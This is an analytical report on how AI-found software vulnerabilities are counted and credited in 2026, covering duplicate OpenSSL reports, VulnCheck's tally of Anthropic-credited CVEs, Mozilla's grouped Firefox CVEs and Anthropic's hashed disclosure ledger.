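The official record makes it hard to tell who reported the vulnerability first. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28386* (2026) lists Fort, Kohout and Gaynor as reporters, without dates, and gives the discovery method as "UNKNOWN". It also lists Gaynor as a developer of the fix, which OpenSSL's advisory does not. The record shows that OpenSSL reserved the CVE number on 27 February, before Gaynor's report, but this helps only readers who already know when he reported it.

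The double count could also affect tallies of critical flaws. OpenSSL rated the flaw low because it can at worst crash a program and does not disclose information. CISA, which added its own container to the record, scored it 9.1, in the critical range, partly for a high impact on confidentiality. VulnCheck and AISLE both show the 9.1 score, so adding their lists of critical flaws together would count this flaw twice.

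Overlaps like this one were common in OpenSSL by the spring of 2026. Eight people reported CVE-2026-28389, one of the two CMS flaws, in six reports. Nathan Sportsman of the security company Praetorian sent the first on 13 February, and Joshua Rogers of AISLE sent the last on 30 March. AISLE's report of the other CMS flaw, CVE-2026-28390, was the third of four.

The June 2026 entries in a later version of OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* include CVE-2026-35188, credited to finders from AISLE, Nvidia and the University of Illinois. They also include CVE-2026-34182, which lists Gaynor as one of four finders. A copy of the advisory at Linux From Scratch gives the date of each finder's report, and Gaynor's was the second, five weeks after the first.

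### Three ways to avoid the double count

The simplest remedy is to merge the companies' lists and count each CVE number once. A second is to divide the credit for each flaw among those who reported it, and a third is to credit only the first report. All three can be tried on the seven flaws in OpenSSL's April advisory because it gives dates for every report. The table includes Theori's Xint because the advisory credits one flaw to "Quoc Tran (Xint.io - US Team)".

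| Counting method | AISLE | Anthropic | Xint | Everyone else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every CVE that names them | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Distinct CVE numbers | – | – | – | – | 7 |
| Credit split equally between reports | 2.92 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.58 | 7 |
| First report only | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The first row shows the problem: the separate totals add up to ten, although there are only seven flaws.

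Counting distinct CVE numbers removes duplicates and requires only those numbers. Six of the seven flaws have credits that name AISLE, Anthropic or Xint, and CVE-2026-28386 counts once, however many companies claim it. This method cannot compare the companies. It also counts CVE-2026-28389 as an AI company's find, although OpenSSL had received five other reports before AISLE's and would presumably have fixed the flaw anyway. The method works only for flaws that have a CVE number, so it cannot remove duplicates from companies' counts of unpublished findings.

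Splitting the credit keeps the sum at seven and gives each company a figure, but it requires choosing how to split it. AISLE gets half of CVE-2026-28386 if each report has an equal share and two thirds if each person does. Each later report also reduces the shares of earlier reporters. Praetorian's share of CVE-2026-28389 is a sixth, but the same work would have earned it a fifth if Rogers had not sent his report.

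Counting only first reports gives whole numbers and a clear rule. AISLE's count falls from five to three, and Anthropic's from one to zero. This seems right for measuring who improved OpenSSL's security, since one report of each flaw was enough. But it is a poor measure of what AI can do. If Gaynor used a model to find CVE-2026-28386, his success is evidence about that model even though AISLE reported the flaw nine weeks earlier. The method also depends on dates that are often missing from CVE records, including the record for this flaw.

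Distinct CVE numbers are the safest choice for a total across several companies, because anyone can repeat the count from the public lists. First reports are better for comparing companies, but only in projects that publish the date of each report, as OpenSSL does.

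## The April 2026 count of CVEs credited to Anthropic, and Firefox's bug totals

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had proved unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not plan to release it publicly. It launched Project Glasswing the same day, giving access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities and promised a public report within 90 days. In October 2026 Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger access programme with newer models.

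The announcement did not include a list of CVE numbers. Patrick Garrity, a security researcher at VulnCheck, kept hearing people ask what Glasswing had found, so he searched the CVE records and published a count on 15 April. He found 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers and partners, and only one that he could tie to Glasswing. Six days later Mozilla released Firefox 150, with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that it said Mythos Preview had found. Both counts can be right, because Mozilla grouped the 271 vulnerabilities under three CVEs and did not name Claude in the credits for any of the three.

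### From 75 records to 40

Garrity began with the Glasswing announcement and the advisories on Anthropic's security research site, but neither had a complete list. According to his VulnCheck post, he then searched every CVE record for the word "anthropic" and read the 75 that matched. He excluded 35 because the flaws were in Anthropic's own tools, such as Claude Code, or in other companies' integrations, leaving 40.

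The other 40 name Anthropic in their credits. Firefox has 28 of them and the encryption library wolfSSL has nine. The web server NGINX Plus, the operating system FreeBSD and OpenSSL have one each. Garrity's list shows the credit for every CVE, and the credits use five different wordings.

| Product | CVEs | Credit | Names Claude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 28 | Seven named researchers "using Claude from Anthropic" | Yes |
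| wolfSSL | 8 | "Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" | Yes |
| wolfSSL | 1 | "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" | No |
| NGINX Plus | 1 | "Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" | Yes |
| FreeBSD | 1 | "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" | Yes |
| OpenSSL | 1 | "Alex Gaynor (Anthropic)", after two people from AISLE | No |

Garrity's total of 40 is correct, but his text doesn't quite match his list. He writes that ten of the CVEs came from work with Calif, an independent security research firm, counting the NGINX flaw and all nine wolfSSL flaws. But the list credits one of the wolfSSL flaws, CVE-2026-5194, to Carlini, which leaves nine CVEs for Calif. Garrity also sorts the credits into three groups (the core Anthropic team, Carlini alone, and Calif), and Gaynor's OpenSSL credit fits none of them.

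Software makers had published 30 of the 40 CVEs before Glasswing launched on 7 April. The largest batch is 22 Firefox CVEs from 24 February. That number matches the 22 security bugs that Mozilla fixed after a scan with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. The same seven researchers share every Firefox credit, and one of them, Carlini, is named on three quarters of the 40 CVEs.

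### Credits that name only an employer

Two of the 40 credits list a person's employer but no model. One is Gaynor's, for CVE-2026-28386, the OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had reported first. The credit doesn't show whether he used Claude.

Evidence outside the record suggests that Mythos Preview found CVE-2026-5194. *How Claude Mythos Preview helped harden wolfSSL* says that Anthropic ran the model on wolfSSL's code, and that the findings led to eight CVEs and prompted the release of version 5.9.1. It thanks Carlini and his colleagues for running the model. wolfSSL doesn't list the eight CVE numbers, but CVE-2026-5194 affected versions before 5.9.1 and has Carlini's name on it, so the model probably found it. VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview built an exploit for this flaw. That is weaker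 evidence, since a model can build an exploit for a flaw that somebody else found.

Garrity's list therefore mixes flaws found with an AI model and flaws found by people who work for an AI company. A tally of AI-found flaws could start with the 38 credits that name Claude and add CVE-2026-5194 based on wolfSSL's account, but there is no good reason to include Gaynor's. All 40 belong in a tally of what Anthropic's staff and partners have contributed.

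Even a credit that names Claude can leave it unclear who did what. Calif ran a programme called MAD Bugs ("Month of AI-Discovered Bugs"), which Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026) describes as pairing top models with human expertise. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* describes such a pairing on the NGINX flaw. As Calif's researchers worked out how serious the flaw was, they chose which obstacle to tackle and Claude did the detailed work. They write that Claude could test ideas faster than they could but "didn't generate them".

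Calif's role in CVE-2026-5446, one of the wolfSSL flaws, looks different. *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43*, an entry in the ledger of findings that Anthropic opened in May 2026, is labelled "Discovered by Claude Mythos Preview" and mentions Calif only as the firm that reported the flaw to wolfSSL. Calif may have done more than the entry records, such as checking the report. But Garrity's list credits the NGINX and wolfSSL flaws identically, so a reader would assume that the people and the model split the work in the same way.

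### The one CVE tied to Glasswing

The CVE that Garrity describes as explicitly attributed to Glasswing and Mythos Preview is CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw that could let an attacker run code on a file server over the network. That attribution appears in Anthropic's own publications. FreeBSD (2026) published its advisory on 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic announced either name, and credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic".

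The last step of Garrity's count therefore relies on different evidence from the earlier ones. Anyone can search the CVE records to get the 75 matches, then read them to get the 40. The final count of one can't be reproduced from those records, because the record for CVE-2026-4747 contains neither "Mythos" nor "Glasswing". It requires reading Anthropic's posts and matching the flaw to its CVE number.

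The credit for this flaw also varies between documents. In the copy of the CVE record at GCVE (2026), "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" is a single entry with the role "finder". A program that treats each entry as one finder's name would list that whole phrase as a person's name. The NVD data shown alongside the record has no credits. In *rpcsec_gss*, markj (2026), the developer who wrote the fix, put only "Reported by: Nicholas Carlini" and an Anthropic email address.

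Carlini was more precise in his report to FreeBSD, which Anthropic later published in its ledger entry *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*. He told the developers that he had used a language model to find the bug, but had validated it and written the email himself. The entry ends with a standard acknowledgement that Claude discovered the flaw and Anthropic's security team triaged it. VulnCheck says the model identified and exploited the flaw "fully autonomously".

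These accounts are compatible if "autonomously" covers only the search. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the team gave the model a program's source code and a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability, then left it to read the code, run the program and test its guesses. Each copy of the model started from a different file so they would not all find the same bug. Nearly all the flaws in the post came from runs in which nobody stepped in after the first prompt. People still chose the programs and wrote the prompt, and for CVE-2026-4747 a person checked the result before reporting it. In Heelan's experiment, o3 had much less freedom because it could not run code.

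On 9 June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that CVE-2026-4747 was missing from Anthropic's ledger. The ledger now has an entry for it, with a public release date of 2 June. Garrity later found that dates in the ledger don't always match the day an entry appeared.

The figure of one is too low as a count of what Mythos Preview had found by then. If wolfSSL is right about its eight CVEs, at least nine of the 40 came from the model. Garrity could not have learned this from the credits, which name Claude without a version or name only Anthropic. Anthropic itself ran the model on wolfSSL's code, so the wolfSSL flaws might not count as Glasswing finds under a strict definition that covers only flaws the partner organisations found in their own software. None of the credits in the list would identify flaws of that kind.

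### What a search for "Anthropic" misses

Garrity warns that credits are not standardised and that his count is incomplete. The simplest gap is that some CVE records list no credits, including those for the ksmbd flaw found with o3 and the Microsoft flaw found by XBOW.

Other credits name the partner and leave out Anthropic. A search for "Calif.io" in GCVE's *Vulnerability Credits*, an index of the names in credits, returns 25 different spellings. Of the 27 credits that use the ten most common spellings, 15 include Anthropic's name and 12 name only Calif or one of its staff, as in "Calif.io" or "Dung Do of Calif.io". Some of the 12 may well be for flaws that people found without AI, so adding all of them to the list would be a mistake too. The index also includes a credit from F5, the company behind NGINX Plus, written as a full sentence beginning "F5 acknowledges Calif.io in collaboration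 with Claude". Garrity's one-word search caught this credit, but a search for the exact wording usually used to credit Calif would miss it.

Calif's first two MAD Bugs, published on 30 March, were in the text editors Vim and GNU Emacs. Neither program is in Garrity's list, perhaps because the flaws had no published CVE record by 15 April or because their records did not contain the word "Anthropic".

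The April list also mostly leaves out flaws found by Claude users who have no connection with Anthropic. For example, Naveen Sunkavally used Claude to help find CVE-2026-34197, a flaw in the messaging software Apache ActiveMQ, but the list has no Apache entries. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) quotes him describing the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". By his estimate, AI contributed as much to this find as to any on the list. The list measures the output of Anthropic and its collaborators, not the total number of flaws people have found with Anthropic's models.

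Some flaws never get a CVE number. In February 2026, before Glasswing, Anthropic announced that it had found more than 500 vulnerabilities and described three of them, in OpenSC, Ghostscript and CGIF. In *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, a post to a public security mailing list, Malcolm (2026) reported that none of the three seemed to have a CVE and that two of the fixes did not seem to be in any release. He wondered whether the maintainers disagreed about how much the flaws mattered, and whether the rest of the 500 lacked CVEs too.

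On its Glasswing page, Anthropic also describes a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, and several flaws in the Linux kernel that the model combined, all without CVE numbers. According to VulnCheck's post, all three cases were still under embargo pending fixes from the maintainers. But Anthropic describes them all as patched, and Carlini and colleagues were already calling the OpenBSD flaw "now-patched" on 7 April, so a pending fix can't explain why at least that flaw has no number.

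The flaws that Anthropic had not yet disclosed were by far the largest gap in the April count. Carlini and colleagues write that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the team had found. For some of the others, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents it was keeping private. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April. A hash is not evidence that the flaw is real, and nobody can match it to a CVE number until the document is public.

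A count of public CVEs made eight days after the announcement was therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic's "thousands" was accurate. By then, Anthropic's human reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. That supports the claim better than the CVE records could, but Anthropic chose and paid the reviewers. The list grew as more flaws became public. Garrity soon added a flaw in the encryption library Bouncy Castle, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 126 published CVEs from Anthropic's findings by July.

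### Firefox 150: 271 bugs and three CVEs

Firefox has more CVEs than any other product in Garrity's list, but the April search could not have revealed most of the bugs Claude found there. Mozilla normally assigns a separate CVE to each bug reported from outside, and groups bugs its own staff find into "rollup" CVEs, each covering many bugs. Bugs that Anthropic's researchers sent in were outside reports, but those Mozilla's staff found by running Anthropic's model themselves were internal.

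Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains how the second arrangement worked. Mozilla had tried earlier models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they raised too many false alarms for wide use. After Mozilla's engineers fixed the first bugs that Anthropic sent in February, they built a system on their existing fuzzing infrastructure. The system gave each copy of a model one file of Firefox's code, told it that the file contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and write a test that triggered it. Other parts of the system removed duplicates of known bugs and passed the rest to engineers. Mozilla started with Opus 4.6 and switched to Mythos Preview when it got access.

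Mozilla's engineers had accepted and fixed all 271 bugs by the time of the release, so the figure is much more reliable than a count of raw findings, which can include duplicates and mistakes. It is less certain how many of the bugs are vulnerabilities. Mozilla called all 271 "vulnerabilities" in its April announcement but mostly calls them "bugs" in its May post. It rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low, and it defines a low-rated bug as annoying but far from harming users. It judges severity mainly from how the browser crashes and generally doesn't build an exploit to check.

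Mozilla (2026) lists the three grouped CVEs in its advisory for Firefox 150, and the post in May gives the number of bugs in each:

- CVE-2026-6784 covers 154 bugs.
- CVE-2026-6785 covers 55 bugs.
- CVE-2026-6786 covers 107 bugs.

These add up to 316, which is 45 more than Mozilla attributed to Mythos Preview. Mozilla explains that its staff also find bugs with fuzzers, by hand and with other models. It doesn't break down each group by method, but Mythos Preview must have contributed to all three, because even if the other 45 bugs were all in the smallest group, that group would still have ten from Mythos Preview.

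| Batch of Firefox bugs | Bugs | CVEs | Bugs per CVE | Credits name Claude? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found with Opus 4.6, fixed in Firefox 148 | 22 | 22 | 1 | Yes |
| Reported by Anthropic, fixed in Firefox 150 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Found with Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 | 3 (shared) | 90.3 | No |
| All bugs in the three grouped CVEs | 316 | 3 | 105.3 | No |

Between Firefox 148 and Firefox 150, the number of bugs Mozilla attributed to its work with Claude rose from 22 to 271, while the number of CVEs covering them fell from 22 to three.

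The grouped CVEs would not have appeared in a search for AI credits anyway, because Mozilla's advisory credits them to named employees and "the Mozilla Fuzzing Team". Brian Grinstead and Christian Holler, two of the three people who wrote the post about Mythos Preview, are named in all three credits. Someone who read only the advisory would probably conclude that people and fuzzers had found these bugs.

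Three other CVEs in the same advisory, CVE-2026-6746, CVE-2026-6757 and CVE-2026-6758, credit Anthropic's researchers "using Claude from Anthropic". Mozilla says these are separate from the 271 bugs it attributed to Mythos Preview in Firefox 150. Anthropic had submitted them a couple of months earlier. Repeating Garrity's search after the release would have found these three CVEs but none of the 271 bugs.

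This release has three AI-credited CVEs and at least six CVEs that cover at least one AI-found bug. AI found at least 274 of the bugs, since other models may have found some of the remaining 45. If Mozilla had given each of the 271 bugs its own CVE and credited Claude, Garrity's list would have grown from 40 to 311 even though no more bugs had been found.

### How Mozilla forms the groups

The titles of the three grouped CVEs suggest that Mozilla sorted the bugs by the versions of Firefox that contained them. Besides its regular releases, Mozilla maintains Extended Support Releases (ESR), older versions that receive security fixes for longer. CVE-2026-6784 covers bugs in Firefox 149 only. The bugs in CVE-2026-6786 were also in ESR 140, and those in CVE-2026-6785 were also in ESR 140 and ESR 115. Under this scheme, the number of CVEs depends on how many versions Mozilla supports, so the same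 three CVEs could have covered 3,000 bugs.

This grouping seems to conflict with the CVE Program's rule that independently fixable vulnerabilities should have different numbers, though the rule's wording is "should". Mozilla reasonably defends its groups by pointing out that some browser makers assign no CVEs to bugs they find themselves, which discloses even less. In the advisory, Mozilla also claims only that some of the bugs showed signs of memory corruption and that some could presumably have been exploited. Listing 316 CVE numbers would add little for someone deciding whether to update Firefox, because one update fixes everything, but the groups hide almost all of the AI-found flaws from anyone trying to count them.

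Mozilla makes exceptions for some internal finds and gives them their own entries. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that the Firefox 150 advisory listed 41 CVEs, and a later version of the advisory lists 43. The two additions appear to be CVE-2026-7321 and CVE-2026-8091, whose numbers are out of sequence with the rest. Both are internal finds credited to the Mozilla Fuzzing Team.

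Grouping also affects severity counts. All three grouped CVEs are rated "high". The 91 bugs from Mythos Preview that Mozilla rated moderate or low are therefore under CVEs rated high, and the 180 it rated high add at most three to the count of high-severity CVEs.

Like Firefox 150, versions 149.0.2, 150.0.1 and 150.0.2 included fixes for bugs that Mythos Preview found. Mozilla's (2026) advisory for 150.0.1 again has a grouped CVE, CVE-2026-7322, credited to three people and the fuzzing team.

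Mozilla's figures for all of April give a better idea of the model's share. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The total includes the 271, another 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 that Mozilla found internally. Mozilla divides the 111 roughly into thirds: bugs found with Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, bugs its system found with other models, and bugs found by methods such as fuzzing. If each third is about 37 bugs, Mythos Preview accounts for about 308 bugs, and all the models in Mozilla's system account for about 345, or 82% of the month's total. Outside reporters may also have used AI, so AI's full share could be higher.

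CVE counts rose much less. In May, Garrity said Mozilla's CVEs had grown 157% for the year to date, to about two and a half times as many as before. Mozilla's bug fixes in April were at least 14 times the usual monthly number in 2025. The periods differ, and the increase in fixes was concentrated in April, so the rates are not directly comparable. But grouping internal bugs under shared CVEs would make CVEs rise less than fixes, because hundreds of extra bugs add only a few CVEs.

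Outsiders can check little of this. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Because of the interest in the Mythos Preview work, it released 12 reports early, including one for a 20-year-old bug, and it describes the selection as somewhat arbitrary. Other engineers can use these reports to judge the quality of individual finds, but the total of 271 and the division between models and other methods come from Mozilla's own records.

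## Anthropic's disclosure ledger: findings, CVEs and GitHub advisories

In April 2026 Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some reports it was keeping private. On 22 May it opened a public ledger that uses the same method for flaws its Claude models find in open-source software. A dashboard on the ledger's page gives running totals.

The day after launch, Coopersmith (2026) posted *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* to a public security mailing list, quoting the launch figure of 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed across 281 open-source projects. "Disclosed" here means that Anthropic had told the maintainers privately. In its 2 November update, Anthropic (2026) put the total at 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects.

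### How to check an entry

Each ledger entry starts with a 128-character hash, which a standard formula called SHA-3-512 computes from the text of the finding. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text, so Anthropic can publish the hash without helping attackers.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the text names the project and the code version the model examined, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and includes severity ratings from Claude and, if one has reviewed the finding, an outside security firm. It also contains a separate hash of the proof of concept.

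At first the public sees only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has notified the maintainer, the entry also shows a status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, the entry also shows the project's name, the bug type and the finding's identifier, which begins with ANT. This window is the time Anthropic gives maintainers before it publishes, normally 90 days for reports made before 2027.

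Anthropic then posts the full text as a file. A reader can download it, run a command such as `openssl dgst -sha3-512 finding.json`, and compare the result with the hash in the ledger. If the two hashes match, Anthropic has not changed the description or the sealed severity ratings since it computed the hash.

A match proves that the text existed by the time the hash became public, but not that it existed on the date printed beside the hash. That date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. Showing that Anthropic had described a flaw by 1 July would require a copy of the ledger that an outsider had saved by then. Such copies may be scarce for the early months, because the ledger had received only two bulk updates by 8 September, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle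 In*.

As with the April hashes, a match doesn't show that the flaw is real. By 2 November Anthropic had marked 419 entries as withdrawn. Some were findings it had retracted, while others duplicated a known issue or were replaced by a new entry after an edit.

A match also doesn't show that the flaw was new. Garrity found 18 published findings that had a patch before Anthropic reported them. One example from his June post is ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE, a flaw in the workflow software Temporal, now numbered CVE-2026-5199.

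Hashes have another weakness, because a publisher could hash many claims and reveal only the ones that turned out to be true. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash, so anyone can count the entries it has withdrawn or not yet revealed. But it adds only findings that it has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, compared with 37,966 candidates on the dashboard. The other 30,600 or so have no hash, so outsiders must rely on Anthropic's count of them.

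### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The dashboard's figures for 2 November cover several stages between a model's first suspicion and a repair.

| Stage | Count | What Anthropic counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before any review |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms have assessed |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real |
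| Reported after review | 1,862 | Findings that reached maintainers through the firms' review |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings that Anthropic sent without this independent check |
| Total reported | 5,087 | The sum of the two rows above |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer has responded |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws that maintainers fixed after the report |
| Identifiers | 733 | 230 CVEs and 503 GHSAs for findings in the ledger, patched or not |

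Not every row counts a subset of the row before it. About 63% of the reported findings were sent directly to maintainers without going through the outside firms, so the 5,087 reported findings are not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed ones. Anthropic warns that these direct reports may include false positives. Some of them went to maintainers who had asked for unchecked findings.

Confirmed findings also outnumber reports sent after review by 4,147. Some of the confirmed findings are duplicates of known bugs. Anthropic also says it has not had the capacity to report many confirmed bugs, but it doesn't say how many.

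An acknowledgement means only that the maintainer replied, and the reply could be a rejection. A patch is stronger evidence, although users may not have installed it.

Anthropic calls the confirmed findings "true positives" and says they make up 94.2% of the reviewed findings. They include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code. The figure of 6,009 is therefore not a count of new flaws or of flaws that will be fixed. Anthropic describes the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

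The rate also can't be applied to unreviewed candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or high in severity, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. Multiplying 37,966 by 94.2%, which gives almost 35,800, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the number of real flaws.

Reports to curl, a widely used data transfer tool, show how much worse unreviewed findings can be. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). He had examined 34 of them by 6 November. Of those 34, he had found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and left nine undecided, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Only 24% of the reports he had decided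 on were vulnerabilities.

VulnCheck treats the curl result as a reason to doubt the 94.2%, but both figures can be right. The 94.2% covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed, while VulnCheck attributes the curl reports to OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a model's findings to maintainers before any person has reviewed them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company started the service because people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

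A better reason to question the 94.2% is that confirmations grew by more than reviews. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports 5,008 findings reviewed and 4,576 confirmed, or 91.4%, as of 26 August. By 2 November, the number reviewed had grown by 1,368 and the number confirmed by 1,433. New reviews alone can't explain this, because even if the firms had confirmed every new finding, the rate would have reached only 93.2%.

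The number of rejected findings must have fallen from 432 to 367. Either somebody reclassified at least 65 rejected findings as valid, or Anthropic stopped counting them. Anthropic dropped some withdrawn findings from other totals in the same update. If it dropped them here too, part of the improvement came from leaving rejected findings out of the calculation.

### Two findings, three CVEs, four identifiers

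One finding can have several identifiers, as two entries in the ledger show, so the figure of 733 identifiers is not the number of flaws.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src* describes a way for a local user to gain extra privileges on FreeBSD. It is one finding, but its title joins two flaws with a plus sign: a use-after-free in the terminal code and an error in the memory management code.

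FreeBSD published separate advisories for two kernel flaws on 21 April 2026. *Kernel use-after-free bug in the TIOCNOTTY handler* (2026) covers CVE-2026-5398, and *Missing large page handling in pmap_pkru_update_range()* (2026) covers CVE-2026-6386. Both credit "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The flaws are in different parts of the kernel, so separate CVE numbers seem right under the CVE Program's rule about independently fixable vulnerabilities.

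The other entry, ANT-2026-Y5M37QY4, is a single memory error in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. It has one CVE (CVE-2026-15165) and one GHSA (GHSA-3q2h-7599-7r76).

Together, the two findings cover three flaws and have three CVEs and four identifiers. In this case, counting CVEs gives the correct number of flaws, while counting findings gives one too few and counting identifiers gives one too many.

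Searching other databases would add more identifiers. For example, vuln.today's *FreeBSD Kernel CVE-2026-6386* (2026) lists a European Union identifier and a GHSA, GHSA-99g5-mwj2-6xjq, for that flaw. The GHSA is not in Anthropic's list, probably because GitHub created it automatically when it imported the CVE.

FreeRDP, a remote desktop program, is a harder case. Anthropic links each of three GHSAs to the same three findings. Those findings also have four CVEs, two of them for ANT-2026-RXYVE4DZ alone.

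| Entries | Findings | CVEs | GHSAs | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wireshark, ANT-2026-Y5M37QY4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| FreeRDP, three findings | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sum | 5 | 7 | 4 | 11 |

Anyone who counted a finding each time it appears in the GHSA list would get nine for FreeRDP instead of three.

On 2 November the public lists contained 95 CVEs and 63 GHSAs, or 158 identifiers for 98 findings. Ninety-one findings had at least one CVE, and seven had only a GHSA. The ratio of identifiers to findings can't be safely applied to all 733 identifiers, because Anthropic had listed 41% of the CVEs but only 13% of the GHSAs, and the listed identifiers may differ a lot from the rest. The number of separate flaws behind the 733 is unknown.

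The total is also larger than the number of patches, but a patched flaw may have no identifier, since some maintainers release a fix without an advisory. Some findings also get an identifier before they get a fix.

The identifier for a finding can also change. In June, Garrity looked up a flaw in the publishing software Ghost, CVE-2026-26980, under ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR. By November, Anthropic listed it under ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. Someone who merged June and November lists of findings would count the flaw twice unless they also compared the CVE numbers.

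### The ledger and VulnCheck's 40

VulnCheck built its April list of 40 CVEs by searching CVE records for the word "anthropic". Eleven of the 40 are among the 95 CVEs that Anthropic had listed in its ledger by 2 November: all nine wolfSSL flaws, the NGINX flaw CVE-2026-27654 and the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747. The 28 Firefox CVEs and the OpenSSL flaw CVE-2026-28386 are not in the ledger.

Anthropic's and VulnCheck's lists contain 124 different CVEs. Of these, 84 are only in Anthropic's list, 29 are only in VulnCheck's, and 11 are in both, so adding the two lists' totals gives 135.

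Most of the 84 probably became public after April. However, two of the wolfSSL flaws, CVE-2026-5295 and CVE-2026-5448, have numbers close to those of the nine that VulnCheck found. Either wolfSSL had not yet published these two, or their records did not mention Anthropic.

The ledger also helps attribute CVE-2026-5194, the wolfSSL flaw whose credit names Carlini and Anthropic but no model. Anthropic lists it there as ANT-2026-7DG11TPA. Because the ledger covers flaws found by Claude, the listing supports wolfSSL's account that the model found it.

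CVE-2026-28386 may be missing from the ledger because AISLE reported it nine weeks before Anthropic's Alex Gaynor did. Anthropic can withdraw an entry that duplicates a known issue, and if it does so before publishing the details, readers see only the hash. But the ledger includes the Temporal flaw, which had a patch before Anthropic reported it, so an earlier discovery doesn't always keep a flaw off the list. The OpenSSL flaw may instead be missing because Gaynor found it without Claude.

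The absence of the Firefox flaws is harder to explain. Their credits name Claude, and Anthropic says the dashboard's statistics cover all bugs found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anthropic has not excluded all Mozilla software, since it lists CVE-2026-6772, a flaw in Mozilla's encryption library NSS.

The 28 CVEs could be among the 135 that Anthropic counts but has not listed. If so, their listing is overdue, because Mozilla published them in February and March and a 90-day window would have closed by the end of June. Alternatively, Anthropic may never have entered them in the ledger, since its researchers sent their early Firefox reports to Mozilla before the ledger existed. Either way, anyone who relied on the public list would miss the largest group of CVEs whose credits named Claude in April.

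VulnCheck's list had grown to 442 CVEs by 9 November. It now draws on CVE records, GHSAs, changes to the Linux kernel, Anthropic's ledger and advisories that Garrity checks by hand. Anthropic counts 230 CVEs, so at least 212 of the 442 must be outside its count.

VulnCheck compares its 442 CVEs with the 217 findings that Anthropic had marked as fixed, and concludes that it has tracked more than twice as many vulnerabilities as Anthropic has disclosed. But CVEs and findings are different units. When only CVEs are counted, VulnCheck lists 1.9 times as many as Anthropic's full count and 4.7 times as many as the published part of that count.

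### VulnCheck's September audit

On 8 September Garrity compared the totals on the dashboard with the entries in the ledger and found several that did not match.

| Subject | One figure | The other figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 421 patched, on the dashboard | 202 marked fixed, in the ledger |
| CVEs | 70 in the separate CVE list | 82 in the main ledger |
| GHSAs | 49 in the separate GHSA list | 77 in the main ledger |
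| Findings rated high or critical | 91.5% by Claude | 51.3% by maintainers |

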